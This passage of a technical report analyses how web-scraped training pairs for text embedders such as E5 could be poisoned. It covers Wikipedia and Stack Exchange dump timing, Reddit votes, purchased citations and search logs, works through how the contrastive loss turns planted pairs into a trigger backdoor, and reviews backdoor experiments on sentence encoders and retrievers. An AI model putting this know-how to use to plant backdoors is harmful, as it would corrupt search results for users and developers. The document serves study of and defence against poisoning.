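An attacker has little need to time a change to Common Crawl carefully, because a website's owner controls its content and can leave a page up for years. The crawler only has to visit the page. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, unlike Wikipedia, has no trusted curator who could detect a malicious change. They did not estimate how much of Common Crawl an attacker could alter.

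Someone who bought an expired domain that Common Crawl had visited before could put new text into the next snapshot, though not into an old one. The crawler might be more likely to revisit a domain it knows than to visit a new one, but this is a guess. The shares of expired domains in the table above come from lists of images and can't be applied to web text.

Frontrunning would make sense only on pages that someone else moderates, such as a blog with a comment section, and the attacker would have to know when the crawler was coming. Wikimedia copied pages in a fixed order and published its progress, which helped predict when a given page would be copied. A crawl of billions of pages on unrelated sites doesn't provide that information.

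Reddit moderators can remove a poisoned comment, so whether it enters a dataset depends partly on how soon after posting it is collected. Wang and colleagues took their data from Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit posts and comments. If an archive collects comments within seconds, it may keep text that moderators remove an hour later, and an attacker would not need to predict the collection time. An archive that collects comments weeks later will contain only those that moderators left up. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Carlini and colleagues measured this delay, so there is no figure for Reddit comparable to the 6.5% for Wikipedia.

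In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access to its data, so developers can no longer collect recent comments the way E5 did. They would have to get new Reddit pairs from other copies of the data or through an agreement with Reddit, each with its own delay.

### Wikimedia's new procedure

The 6.5% estimate applies to the way Wikimedia made its snapshots in 2022. In January 2026, Wikimedia stopped making mid-month snapshots and began publishing a new kind of export alongside the old one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. Wikimedia now discourages use of some of the old files, including those with every page's full history, but it has no plan to remove the file of current articles.

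Monthly snapshots halve the number of opportunities for an attack but don't change the odds that each attempt succeeds. A developer usually needs just one snapshot. An attacker who edited an article before every snapshot of the year would have twelve chances to get into at least one, but only one chance to get into the snapshot the developer picked.

The new export draws on an internal table of every page's current text, which Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). If each export copies the whole table as of one moment, an article's identification number no longer determines when it is copied, and the 2022 predictions don't apply. Wikipedia might still be vulnerable, because a single cut-off for all articles might be easier to predict than millions of separate ones. The old file of current articles may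 also still follow the old order. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since the change.

Wikimedia has also tightened access to the files. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page lists a limit of three connections per IP address, caps on download speed, and a requirement that download programs identify themselves. These limits protect the servers from heavy users but don't affect people who edit articles.

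Developers can also get the text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which updates its snapshots regularly. In June 2026 it raised its free allowance from 15 to 30 snapshot requests a month (Planet Wikimedia, 2026). A developer who always downloads the latest snapshot will get any bad edits live at that time. But regular updates also replace copies containing bad edits sooner, because the next snapshot will contain the corrected article.

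Wikimedia deletes its dumps after about six months, according to a note with an archived set, Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*. A poisoned edit therefore has a lasting effect only if it is in a snapshot that researchers preserve and reuse, like the 2020 copy used for E5. An attacker can't tell in advance which snapshot that will be.

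### Stack Exchange after 2024

Stack Exchange has published dumps of its users' posts since 2009. In Stack Overflow's *Creative Commons Data Dump Jan '11* (2011), the company said it would release them every three months instead of monthly because each took so much work. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) reports that the files moved there after their first host closed. Wang and colleagues link to that collection as their source of Stack Exchange data for E5.

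Stack Exchange ended its open releases in 2024. It uploaded its last dump to the Internet Archive that April and announced new rules in July, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024). Users now have to log in, download each site's file separately, and declare that they won't use it to train a large language model. It is unclear whether this declaration covers a small embedder such as E5, which starts from BERT, but it seems to cover the newer embedders that start from large language models. In Meta Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, one commenter said the new process makes access harder but doesn't prevent it.

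Volunteers combine the company's separate files and upload them without its approval. One such release, *Stack Exchange data dump*, covers data up to 31 March 2026. A developer who wants Stack Exchange pairs can therefore use the company's files, an unofficial copy or the open dump of April 2024, which lacks more recent posts.

Frontrunning seems possible in principle. Recent dumps end on the last day of a quarter, so the cut-off date is known in advance, and a post that moderators would soon remove might still be up then. But the cut-off date doesn't show when the company copies the posts, and if it copies them a week later, moderators have an extra week to act. A rule like E5's, which required an upvote, adds another obstacle. An answer that looks sound and stays up would not depend on timing, and it could appear in every later dump, whereas a removed answer would appear in at most one.

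Stack Exchange's data dumps show that a stored file may also not match the website. The dump of 30 June 2025 contained false entries that served as watermarks, according to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2026). The blogger Mendhak mentions watermarks too, but dates them to early 2025. The volunteers who uploaded the December dump had found no watermarks in it by the time they uploaded it. If the false entries looked like ordinary questions and answers, a developer's program could have turned them into training pairs, though nobody seems to have reported this.

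The volunteers, or anyone who passed on a copy, could also alter the text. They would have far more power than a member of the public who posts an answer, because they could change both halves of any pair without getting past moderators or voters. A developer could check a copy against the company's checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But the uploaders of the March 2026 release accuse the company of quietly changing checksums it had already published. If they are right, a mismatch would not show who had changed the file.

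## Observed manipulation of forums, citations and search logs

People have already manipulated several kinds of site that supply text pairs. They wanted to win contests, raise citation counts or, in one case, study persuasion, and nobody has reported that any of them was targeting an embedding model. These cases show how long planted text can last and how much approval it can gain, but nobody appears to have traced any of that text to a training pair.

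### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies there and test whether AI could change people's minds. The team reviewed the replies before posting them, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counselor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in the forum, which has 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

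eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the experiment became known because the researchers emailed the moderators and admitted to it. The moderators told the forum in late April 2025. Reddit then issued what 404 Media calls "formal legal demands" against the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning.

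The Zurich comments could not have reached E5, whose Reddit data ends in August 2022, but a later dataset built by the same rules could have paired each one with the post above it. In a collection the size of E5's, 1,700 pairs would make up 0.0006%, about two and a half times the share used for each target in the simulated attack on LAION-400M. Unlike the LAION test, which tied one picture to one word 1,000 times, the comments answered posts on many subjects, so they would not have taught a model any single association.

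According to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the researchers found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That figure doesn't measure upvotes, though a persuasive comment may collect them.

### What votes can and cannot do

A Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, which is all E5's rule required, so a planted comment passes if readers ignore it. The rule's effect also depends on when the archive recorded the score. If it recorded scores seconds after posting, nearly every comment would have had a score of 1, and the rule would have removed almost nothing.

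*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. In the same study's experiment, giving randomly chosen posts a single upvote raised their later scores on average, and a single downvote lowered them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes this to feedback, in which votes make an item more visible and more people then vote on it. It describes such small nudges as the easiest and most common form of vote manipulation. It considers brigading, in which a large group agrees to vote together, mostly easy to detect.

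Extra upvotes would do little for a comment that already meets E5's Reddit rule, except protect it from later downvotes. A downvote matters more because it lowers the score of a genuine comment that nobody else has voted on from 1 to 0, which removes the pair from the data. In principle, a manipulator could remove competing pairs as well as add poisoned ones, though there is no sign that anyone has done so for this purpose.

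E5 used a Stack Exchange answer only if it had an upvote, so one vote could decide whether an answer became part of a pair. Votes are for sale elsewhere. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) found 68 campaigns on Microworkers, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, that bought 32,832 votes in total. One contestant paid about $204 for 1,703 votes, or $0.12 each, to try to win an expensive trip. The campaigns' votes went to contests and polls, where a worker only has to click. Stack Exchange lets users upvote only after they have earned some reputation, so votes there would probably cost more.

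Platforms' measures against vote manipulation don't always protect a dataset. Reddit used to falsify the numbers of upvotes and downvotes it displayed, a practice that *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) calls "vote fuzzing". It changed both numbers by the same amount, which left the score (upvotes minus downvotes) unchanged. Fuzzing therefore wouldn't have removed manipulated votes from the scores a developer used to filter posts.

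Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's largest site, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release, because they often looked right but were wrong. In June 2023 many moderators went on strike, partly over a company policy that restricted their removal of suspected AI text. It is unclear how many of these answers stayed up and gained upvotes, because neither moderators nor software can reliably identify them. Many of the people who posted them presumably wanted reputation points, but a plausible wrong answer with one upvote would still satisfy E5's rule.

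### False references and purchased citations

Publishers register papers with Crossref, which issues DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scientific papers. They usually also send each paper's reference list, which Crossref stores without checking it against the paper. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) documents lists that contained references found nowhere in the papers.

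A comparison of 3,506 papers from three journals of Technoscience Academy, an Indian publisher, with the papers' Crossref records showed that at least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references, or 9%, were false. The false references were concentrated in 230 papers and mainly benefited two authors. One paper cites seven works, but its Crossref record listed 47. Dimensions, a citation database that uses Crossref's records, showed 13 references for this paper, none of which appears in it.

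*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers became suspicious of an article in another publisher's journal because it had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. They flagged it in May 2022 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. It isn't clear how long the false references had been accumulating by then. The publisher later removed the references at Crossref's request.

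That second paper describes a larger case, with 80,205 false references in 2,782 records of the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. All of them cite the same journal. The first appeared on 14 March 2024, one to a record, and by October some records had 71. On 24 July, Cristian Consonni alerted some of the researchers to an article that had 237 citations three months after publication. New records with false references kept appearing until at least 25 November. One article received 6,059 of these references, the most of any, but two citation databases listed only about 1,700 and 1,800 citations for it. Besançon and colleagues could not establish whether someone had added the references on purpose or the journal's registration process had malfunctioned.

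Other false citations are printed in the papers themselves. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, created a fictional scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name, and paid $300 to a company that sells citations. They received 50 citations in five papers, four of which appeared 33 days after the purchase and the fifth after 40 days. Four of the papers came from one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry, although the fictional scientist's subject was fake news. Two of the papers mentioned none of the works in their bibliographies in the main text, and the other three left out between 69% and 90% of them.

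The same team also tested what it could achieve without paying, by trying to upload the 20 articles to four repositories. arXiv required an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from another scientist, which kept the fictional author out. ResearchGate published the articles at once, and Authorea and OSF did so after two days. The articles cited each other, and Google Scholar gave their invented author 380 citations. Authorea deleted the account two weeks later, but the citations from its copies stayed on Google Scholar. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) had already raised citation counts there with false papers, as they reported in *The Google Scholar Experiment*.

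### Which false citations could become training pairs

E5's citation pairs come from S2ORC, so what matters is how S2ORC decides that one paper cites another. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *S2ORC*, took citations from the papers and not from publishers' records. Their software extracted each bibliography from the PDF, or from the source file where arXiv had one, and compared the title in each entry with the titles of papers in the corpus. It broke both titles into overlapping three-character sequences, giving two sets N₁ and N₂, and computed

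J = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|,  C = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / min(|N₁|, |N₂|),  S = 2JC / (J + C).

J is the share of all the sequences in the two titles that occur in both, and C is the share of the shorter title's sequences that also occur in the other. The software linked the entry to the paper with the highest S if that S was above 0.8. This produced 380.5 million links.

A reference that exists only in Crossref's records never enters this calculation, so none of the 80,205 could have become a citation pair this way. A purchased citation could become a pair because it is printed in the bibliography. A bibliography entry for a nonexistent paper would normally remain unlinked, although Google Scholar counted such entries for the fictional scientist.

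| Manipulation | Where it appears | Could it enter S2ORC-based pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference added to a Crossref record | Publisher's metadata only | No |
| Purchased citation | Printed bibliography | Yes, if the corpus contains both papers |
| Citation of a paper that was never written | Printed bibliography | No, unless its title closely matches a real one |
| False abstract supplied by a publisher | Publisher's metadata | Yes, in title–abstract and abstract–abstract pairs; no known case |

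The last row follows from a different rule. For titles and abstracts, Lo and colleagues preferred the publisher's version to the PDF's text, and 90% of the papers in S2ORC have a publisher's abstract. A dishonest publisher could supply both halves of a title–abstract pair, and a reader of the PDF would see nothing wrong. Besançon and colleagues compared only reference lists, so their work doesn't show whether publishers do this.

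Purchased citations would give an attacker limited control. The buyer writes the cited paper, but the seller chooses the citing papers, which supply the other half of each pair. The company refused to tell Ibrahim and colleagues in advance which journals it would use. It charged $500 for 100 citations, so 1,000 would cost $5,000 at the same rate, if it could deliver that many. Expired image domains gave control of far more training examples for far less money. A developer could exclude many purchased citations by using only references that the main text mentions. But this rule would also discard many legitimate pairs, since S2ORC can match only 41% of its links to such a mention, partly because it has the full text of relatively few papers.

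Later data from the same institute seem to work much the same way. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 2.4 billion citations that the Allen Institute builds from the bibliographies in PDFs. The collection has more than 50 sources, including Crossref, but according to the paper, sources typically supply little more than titles, authors, venues and dates. Another source is the institute's own web crawler, which might pick up a fake paper from an ordinary website.

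The institute also has an embedder, SPECTER, that learns directly from citations. Its training moves the embeddings of two papers closer together if one cites the other, and Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine, uses the embeddings to recommend new papers. Someone who bought citations to impress a hiring committee might therefore unintentionally affect a later version of such a model. Kinney and colleagues don't report any check for purchased citations.

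### Search suggestions and clicks

People manipulate both the suggestions and the click records of search engines. Autocomplete suggestions depend partly on what people search for, so someone promoting a company can pay people, or run software, to search for its name together with a popular phrase. Click fraud is best known from advertising, where fraudsters use software or paid workers to click on ads. The same methods can make a search result look more popular than it is.

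GooAQ's questions came from Google's suggestions, so a manipulated suggestion could have entered the dataset if Google displayed an answer for it. Whoever promoted the suggestion would have influenced only the query half of the pair. No one appears to have audited GooAQ for such entries.

Fake clicks matter for datasets such as Microsoft's ORCAS, released in 2020, which pairs Bing queries with the documents that users clicked. Wang and colleagues do not list ORCAS among E5's sources. Private logs like Snowflake's may be more exposed, if companies form pairs from clicks. Public logs tend to leave out rare queries to protect users' privacy, which would remove an unusual trigger that only one person had typed. A company that trains on its own logs might not remove rare queries.

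A search company can examine its own logs far more closely than a developer can examine a forum archive. It can see whether 500 searches came from one network, whether the users behaved like people before and after, and how long they stayed on the page they clicked. An archive of Reddit comments includes the text, username, time and score, but not the similar records that Reddit keeps of its visitors. Nobody outside a search company can check how well it uses this advantage, because the logs are private.

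### Cases that nobody has found

The known cases are probably not typical of manipulation. The Zurich team reported itself, the false references attracted attention because they produced absurd citation counts, and Ibrahim and colleagues searched for extreme cases. From 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, they selected 1,016 with sudden jumps in citations, narrowed these to 114 authors who had been cited at least 18 times in a single paper, and studied five of the worst. Someone who bought ten citations a year would not have appeared in any of these groups.

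Besançon and colleagues used software to count the references in 47 million papers, and in about 4.2 million it found noticeably fewer than Crossref listed. But the software often missed references in PDFs and didn't count those in supplementary files. They concluded that the method was not effective, so the 4.2 million can't serve as an estimate of manipulation. Some real discrepancies are also innocent. A dentistry journal had extended every list to 155 entries with the same unrelated references, most probably by mistake.

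Poisoned pairs might be even harder to notice than bought votes and citations. People who buy votes or citations want to raise a public number, which others can check for signs of manipulation. An attacker who only wanted to get text into a training set would not need a high score, at least under a rule as lenient as E5's for Reddit. This is a reason to expect undetected cases if anyone is attempting such attacks, but it is not evidence that attempts are happening.

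Evidence can also disappear from the original site. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 32% of the articles citing the five suspicious authors were no longer on the servers that had hosted them. They could not tell whether the hosts or the authors had deleted them. Google Scholar still counted the citations from these articles. A training corpus copied before the deletions would also keep the text, but an investigator who later checked the live site would not find it.

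## What the contrastive loss does with a planted pair

If a planted pair reaches a developer's collection and passes the filters, its effect on the model depends on the loss function. This function is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows when the pair has a strong effect and when it has almost none.

### The loss and its gradient

E5 uses InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss. For query *i* in a batch of N pairs, it is

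L_i = −log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ),  s_ij = cos(q_i, p_j) / τ.

Here q_i is the vector of query *i*, p_j is the vector of passage *j*, and s_ij is their score. Passage *i* came with query *i*, and the other N − 1 passages in the batch are that query's in-batch negatives. The sum runs over all N passages, and the logarithm is natural. The developers choose the temperature τ. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.01, which multiplies every cosine by 100 and so turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score. The batch loss is the average of the L_i.

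The fraction inside the logarithm is P_ii, where P_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik) is the probability the model assigns to passage *j* as the match for query *i*. The loss is then −log P_ii, which is near zero when the probability of the right passage is close to 1.

To see how hard training pulls on a pair, rewrite the loss as L_i = −s_ii + log Σ_j exp(s_ij). When s_ii rises, the first term changes at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of P_ii. The slope, or gradient, is therefore

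∂L_i/∂s_ii = −(1 − P_ii),

and for each negative it is ∂L_i/∂s_ij = P_ij. The pull on the right passage's score is one minus the probability the model already gives it. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the same result for the cosine itself, which makes each gradient 1/τ times as large (100 times for E5). They also show that the pull on the right passage equals the sum of the pushes on all the negatives.

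*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) extends the derivation to the query's vector. A training step moves this vector towards the paired passage and away from a weighted average of the negatives, in which the negatives most similar to the query count most. Because the step adjusts the weights that produce every vector, fitting a planted pair also moves the vectors of other texts, probably most of all those that resemble it, and a backdoor depends on this side effect.

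### An example with E5's settings

Take a batch of 32,768 pairs with a temperature of 0.01, and suppose that all 32,767 negatives have a cosine of 0.60 with the query. If the right passage's cosine is higher by *d*, the loss is

L = log(1 + 32,767 × exp(−d / 0.01)).

*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses an expression of the same form to study how the gradient depends on the temperature and the number of negatives.

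| Cosine of the right passage | Loss | Probability it receives | Pull on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.4 | Almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 10.4 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 5.4 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At 0.60, the model treats all 32,768 passages as equally likely. A planted pair that joins two unrelated texts starts near this point and gets almost the full pull, while a pair at 0.75 gets only a hundredth of it. The pull can't exceed 1, so an absurd pair at 0.50 gets no more than an ordinary mismatch at 0.60. A consistency filter is most likely to remove the pairs that get the strongest pull.

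The example simplifies the similarities. Hugging Face's *e5 small v2* card reports that this model's cosines mostly lie between 0.7 and 1.0, and that only their relative order matters for search. Adding 0.2 to every cosine in the example would leave the losses unchanged. The assumption that all negatives are equally similar matters more. At E5's temperature, a negative at 0.65 is pushed away about 148 times as hard as one at 0.60, so a few close negatives can outweigh thousands of distant ones.

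With E5's settings, the right passage needs a lead of about 0.10 to receive half the probability. Jina's bilingual models use a temperature of 0.05, according to Mohr and colleagues, which would raise the required lead to 0.52 at the same batch size. A planted pair would then keep its pull for longer, but so would every legitimate pair. A smaller batch reduces the pull. If E5 had trained on 1,024 pairs at a time, the pull on a passage at 0.70 would have been 0.04 instead of 0.60, because there would have been fewer negatives.

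Classifiers show a related effect. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data but kept it fixed at test time. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose and then fell, because a very strong trigger made the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they produced little gradient. They proved this for linear models and observed it in ResNet-18, an image classifier. An embedder has no such adjustable trigger strength, but the last row of the table has the same cause.

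### How often training uses a planted pair

E5's training ran for 20,000 steps and processed about 655 million pairs, counting repeats, so each of the 270 million pairs in the dataset was used an average of 2.4 times. If an attacker had planted 250 pairs, those pairs would have appeared about 600 times, or in roughly one batch in 33. With 27,000 planted pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the average batch would have contained 3.3 of them.

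This arithmetic assumes that every pair was equally likely to be selected, which was not quite true. If the weight of 0.3 on scientific papers meant that their pairs were used 0.3 times as often as others, a planted Reddit pair would have come up about 3.2 times and a planted citation pair slightly less than once. If all 250 planted pairs were from Reddit, they would then have appeared in about one batch in 25.

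A planted pair's effect also depends on when it comes up in training. Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, over the first 1,000 steps and then lowered it steadily towards zero. At step 19,000 it was about 5% of its peak, so a pair that came up only then would have had little effect.

The pairs in a batch don't contribute equally. Suppose that in the example, the honest pairs in a batch of 32,768 have all reached 0.75, while one planted pair is still at 0.60. The honest pairs have a combined pull of about 325 and the planted pair has a pull of 1, so the planted pair supplies 0.3% of the total, about 100 times its share of the batch. It has no such advantage early in training, when honest pairs also have low probabilities. The honest pulls also point in many directions and partly cancel out, while planted pairs can all pull the same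 way each time they appear.

Developers can also fill each batch from a single dataset, as Mohr and colleagues did. If 27,000 planted pairs were all among E5's 19 million Stack Exchange pairs, a batch drawn only from Stack Exchange would contain about 47 of them, and other batches would contain none. Training would use the planted pairs the same number of times in total, but each would have many more planted pairs among its negatives.

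### When a shared feature becomes a trigger

A model can fit 250 planted pairs by memorizing each one separately, which leaves new queries unaffected, or by learning one rule that lowers the loss on all of them. If every planted query contains the same unusual word and every planted passage concerns the same product, one such rule is to associate the word with the product. A model that learns this rule has a backdoor, because the rule also applies to new queries containing the word.

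A simplified embedder shows why the second outcome is plausible. Suppose a query's vector were the sum of its words' vectors. Each planted pair would then pull the vectors of all its query words towards the product. A common word such as "server" would get a few of these pulls, and thousands of clean pairs would correct them. The unusual word would get all 250 pulls and almost no correction. Real embedders combine words in far more complicated ways, so this is only an intuition.

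Theory for classifiers supports it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) identifies three factors that decide whether a backdoor works: the share of poisoned data, the direction and size of the change the trigger makes to the input, and the distribution of the clean data. The most effective direction for the trigger is the one in which clean data thins out fastest. Flynn and colleagues find that a trigger works best where clean data varies least, because the classifier has learned little there that counteracts the trigger. In text, the counterpart seems to be a word that honest writers almost never use, though neither paper studied embedders.

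Ordinary pairs that contain the trigger word weaken its effect. A word found in one query in 1,000 would occur in about 270,000 of E5's queries, and each of those pairs would train the model to match the query by its other words. The 250 planted pairs would be less than 0.1% of the word's appearances. If only 50 ordinary queries contained the word, the planted ones would outnumber them five to one.

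Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) measured this in *BFClass*, using a BERT model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted a chosen word at random positions in some reviews, labeled those reviews positive, and looked for the smallest poisoning rate at which the word flipped at least 90% of test reviews. That rate rose almost in proportion to how common the word was. They estimate that the minimum rises by about nine poisoned reviews for every 100 ordinary reviews containing the word. An embedder has no fixed labels and many more possible matches, so the figure of nine probably doesn't apply to it, though the general pattern might.

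### How in-batch negatives oppose the link

Honest pairs can also directly counteract a planted passage. Whenever the passage is in a batch, it serves as a negative for every other query there. If one query in 1,000 contains the trigger, the batch has about 33 honest queries with it, and the loss lowers the planted passage's score for each of them.

The strength of this push depends on how far the backdoor has developed. Suppose an honest query contains the trigger and has a similarity of 0.75 with its correct passage. The push on the planted passage is only 0.0000003 if its similarity to the query is 0.60, like the other negatives, but about 0.5 if it has also reached 0.75. Training therefore opposes the backdoor strongly only once it interferes with honest training queries. If no honest query contains the trigger, this correction never happens. With only 250 planted pairs, most batches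 contain no planted passage to push away, though they may contain honest passages that resemble one.

Planted pairs also serve as negatives for each other. If four of them share a batch and have identical passages, each copy can receive at most a quarter of the probability. This limits how low the loss can go, but the loss still pulls the query towards the shared text until the copies together hold nearly all the probability. If the four passages differ, the trigger alone doesn't identify which passage belongs to which query, so the model also has to use the other words. This hardly matters at 3.3 planted pairs per batch, because almost all the negatives still come from clean pairs, but it would matter more at 47.

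Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, saw signs of this conflict in image models. Earlier attacks had added a fixed trigger to pictures of a target class, but the trained models did not place triggered pictures close to that class. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to spread different pictures apart and to the random cropping and recolouring applied during training. These models learned by matching two altered copies of one picture, so the attacker couldn't pair a trigger with a different picture. An attacker who writes both halves of a text pair can link the trigger to the target directly, which should make the attack easier.

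Jina's loss runs in both directions, so the model must also pick out the right query for each passage. If several planted queries share one passage, the model can't match the passage to a particular one, but it can still use the trigger to distinguish them from the unpoisoned queries in the batch.

### From a changed vector to a changed search

A backdoor gives an attacker control over what a search returns only if the index holds a passage whose embedding is close to those of triggered queries, though it need not be the passage used in training. If a company's index holds only its own manuals, a triggered query may return an irrelevant manual page, which is a fault but gives the attacker no control over what the user reads.

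Even if the right passage is in the index, success in training may not be enough for it to rank highly. The loss compares a passage with 32,767 others, most of them on unrelated subjects. A passage that would usually come near the top of such a batch could still rank below 300 others in a collection of ten million. Many of those would be about the subject of the query and much harder to outrank than random text.

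E5 encodes queries and passages with the same network, and only a short prefix distinguishes them. A link learned from planted queries might therefore also affect passages that contain the trigger, and searches for the product would then return those passages. Systems that use an embedder to classify or group texts have no index, and a trigger could move a text into the wrong class without any planted passage.

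### What calculation leaves open

Memorizing the planted pairs and learning the rule they share lower the loss equally, so the loss can't show which of these a model will do. Only a test on triggered queries that were absent from the training data can distinguish them. The result may depend on how varied the planted queries are, how large the model is and how many times it trains on each pair.

The formula also can't predict how a few hundred planted pairs interact with 270 million clean ones. The pulls calculated above act on scores, and nobody can work out by hand how a network with 110 million weights turns them into changes to the model. AdamW, the optimizer used for E5, also rescales each weight's steps according to recent gradients, so doubling the pull doesn't necessarily double the change.

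A contrastive model may not learn a trigger faster than ordinary meaning. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive models with ordinary classifiers on images. In the classifiers, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones because the trigger was easier to learn, while in the contrastive models the two losses fell at about the same pace. The poisoned examples for the contrastive models were real pictures of the target class, so the model had to learn the trigger and the content together. A text pair built around an odd word might behave more like the classifier's examples.

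The effect of later fine-tuning is just as hard to predict. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned E5 for three passes over the labeled data at a tenth of the earlier learning rate, which was enough to change the embeddings considerably. Fine-tuning on search questions alone raised the retrieval score from 42.9 to 50.3, while using only sentence pairs labeled for implication lowered it to 38.3. These averages don't show what would happen to an association between one rare word and one product.

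*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, a 2021 study of backdoors that researchers built into language models, reports that fine-tuning inevitably causes some forgetting and directly changes a trigger's link to its target if the trigger occurs in the fine-tuning data. Triggers unlike anything in that data survived better. *Apple of Sodom* reports that a backdoor in sentence embeddings can also persist through fine-tuning on later tasks. A rare trigger may thus escape correction in both stages of training, but both papers assume an attacker who controls the training, and neither tested a backdoor planted through a few hundred pairs scattered across a web-scale collection.

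## Poisoning experiments on text encoders and retrievers

Researchers have planted triggers in the training data of sentence embedders, passage retrievers and code search models, and some models of each type reacted to the trigger in new inputs. However, the training sets were at least 270 times smaller than E5's, and the successful attacks poisoned more than 1% of the examples.

The experiments also differ in what the attacker controls. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. Someone who can only post text on the web is limited to data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker also changes the training procedure and gives the victim the finished model.

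### BadCSE and sentence embeddings

*Apple of Sodom* presents BadCSE, a model-poisoning attack. The attacker downloads BERT, plants a backdoor while training it further with a contrastive loss to improve its sentence embeddings, and offers the resulting model to others. The researchers did this once with a million unlabeled sentences from Wikipedia and once with 275,603 labeled examples. Both times, they inserted one of five rare words into 10% of the examples.

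In the targeted version, training pulls every sentence with a trigger towards one fixed sentence. The paper reports success scores of 91.6% to 98.1%, which are probably average similarities between triggered sentences and the target, not the share of inputs on which the attack worked. It describes the score as this similarity in one place and as a rank correlation with human ratings in another, but the researchers gave every such pair the same rating, which makes a rank correlation impossible to compute.

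The researchers also trained small classifiers on the embeddings and measured the share of triggered inputs that were assigned to the target sentence's class. For the model trained on labeled data, this share averaged 91.2% over six tasks. It was above 91% on five of them but only 57% on the one that separates subjective from objective sentences, little better than guessing between two classes.

Normal performance fell by 1.4% on average, but the model trained on unlabeled sentences lost 4.4 points on one benchmark, while the model trained on labeled sentences gained 1 point on another. The attack was fairly weak at poisoning rates below 10% and weakened again above 30%.

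*Apple of Sodom* describes the backdoor as resistant to fine-tuning, but this test trained only a classifier on top of a frozen embedder. The result doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive the second stage of E5's training, which changes the embedder.

The backdoor was mainly in the network's deeper layers, not in the vectors BERT stores for individual words. When the researchers combined a clean model's word vectors with the backdoored model's deeper layers, 200 triggered sentences still got backdoored embeddings. The opposite combination produced normal embeddings. At least in this attack, the trigger word's own vector didn't simply drift towards the target.

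Someone posting text on the web could supply some of what BadCSE needs. A text containing a rare word and a fixed target text can form an ordinary pair if the developer's rules match them. The untargeted version, however, requires control of the training code, which posting text does not give. It replaces the paired sentence's vector with its negative, so that triggered sentences get roughly the opposite of their usual embeddings.

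### Grammatical errors as a trigger

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) changed only text, which put them closer to the position of an outside attacker. Their trigger was grammatical errors that users make on their own, such as a wrong verb form or a missing article.

The researchers trained DPR, a retriever with separate networks for queries and passages, on five sets of questions with matching Wikipedia passages. In 20% of the training pairs, they added errors to both the question and its correct passage but kept the two paired, so the model could learn to match queries with errors to passages with errors. They also added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the search index. The abstract's "corpus poisoning rate of only 0.048%" refers to these passages, not to the training data.

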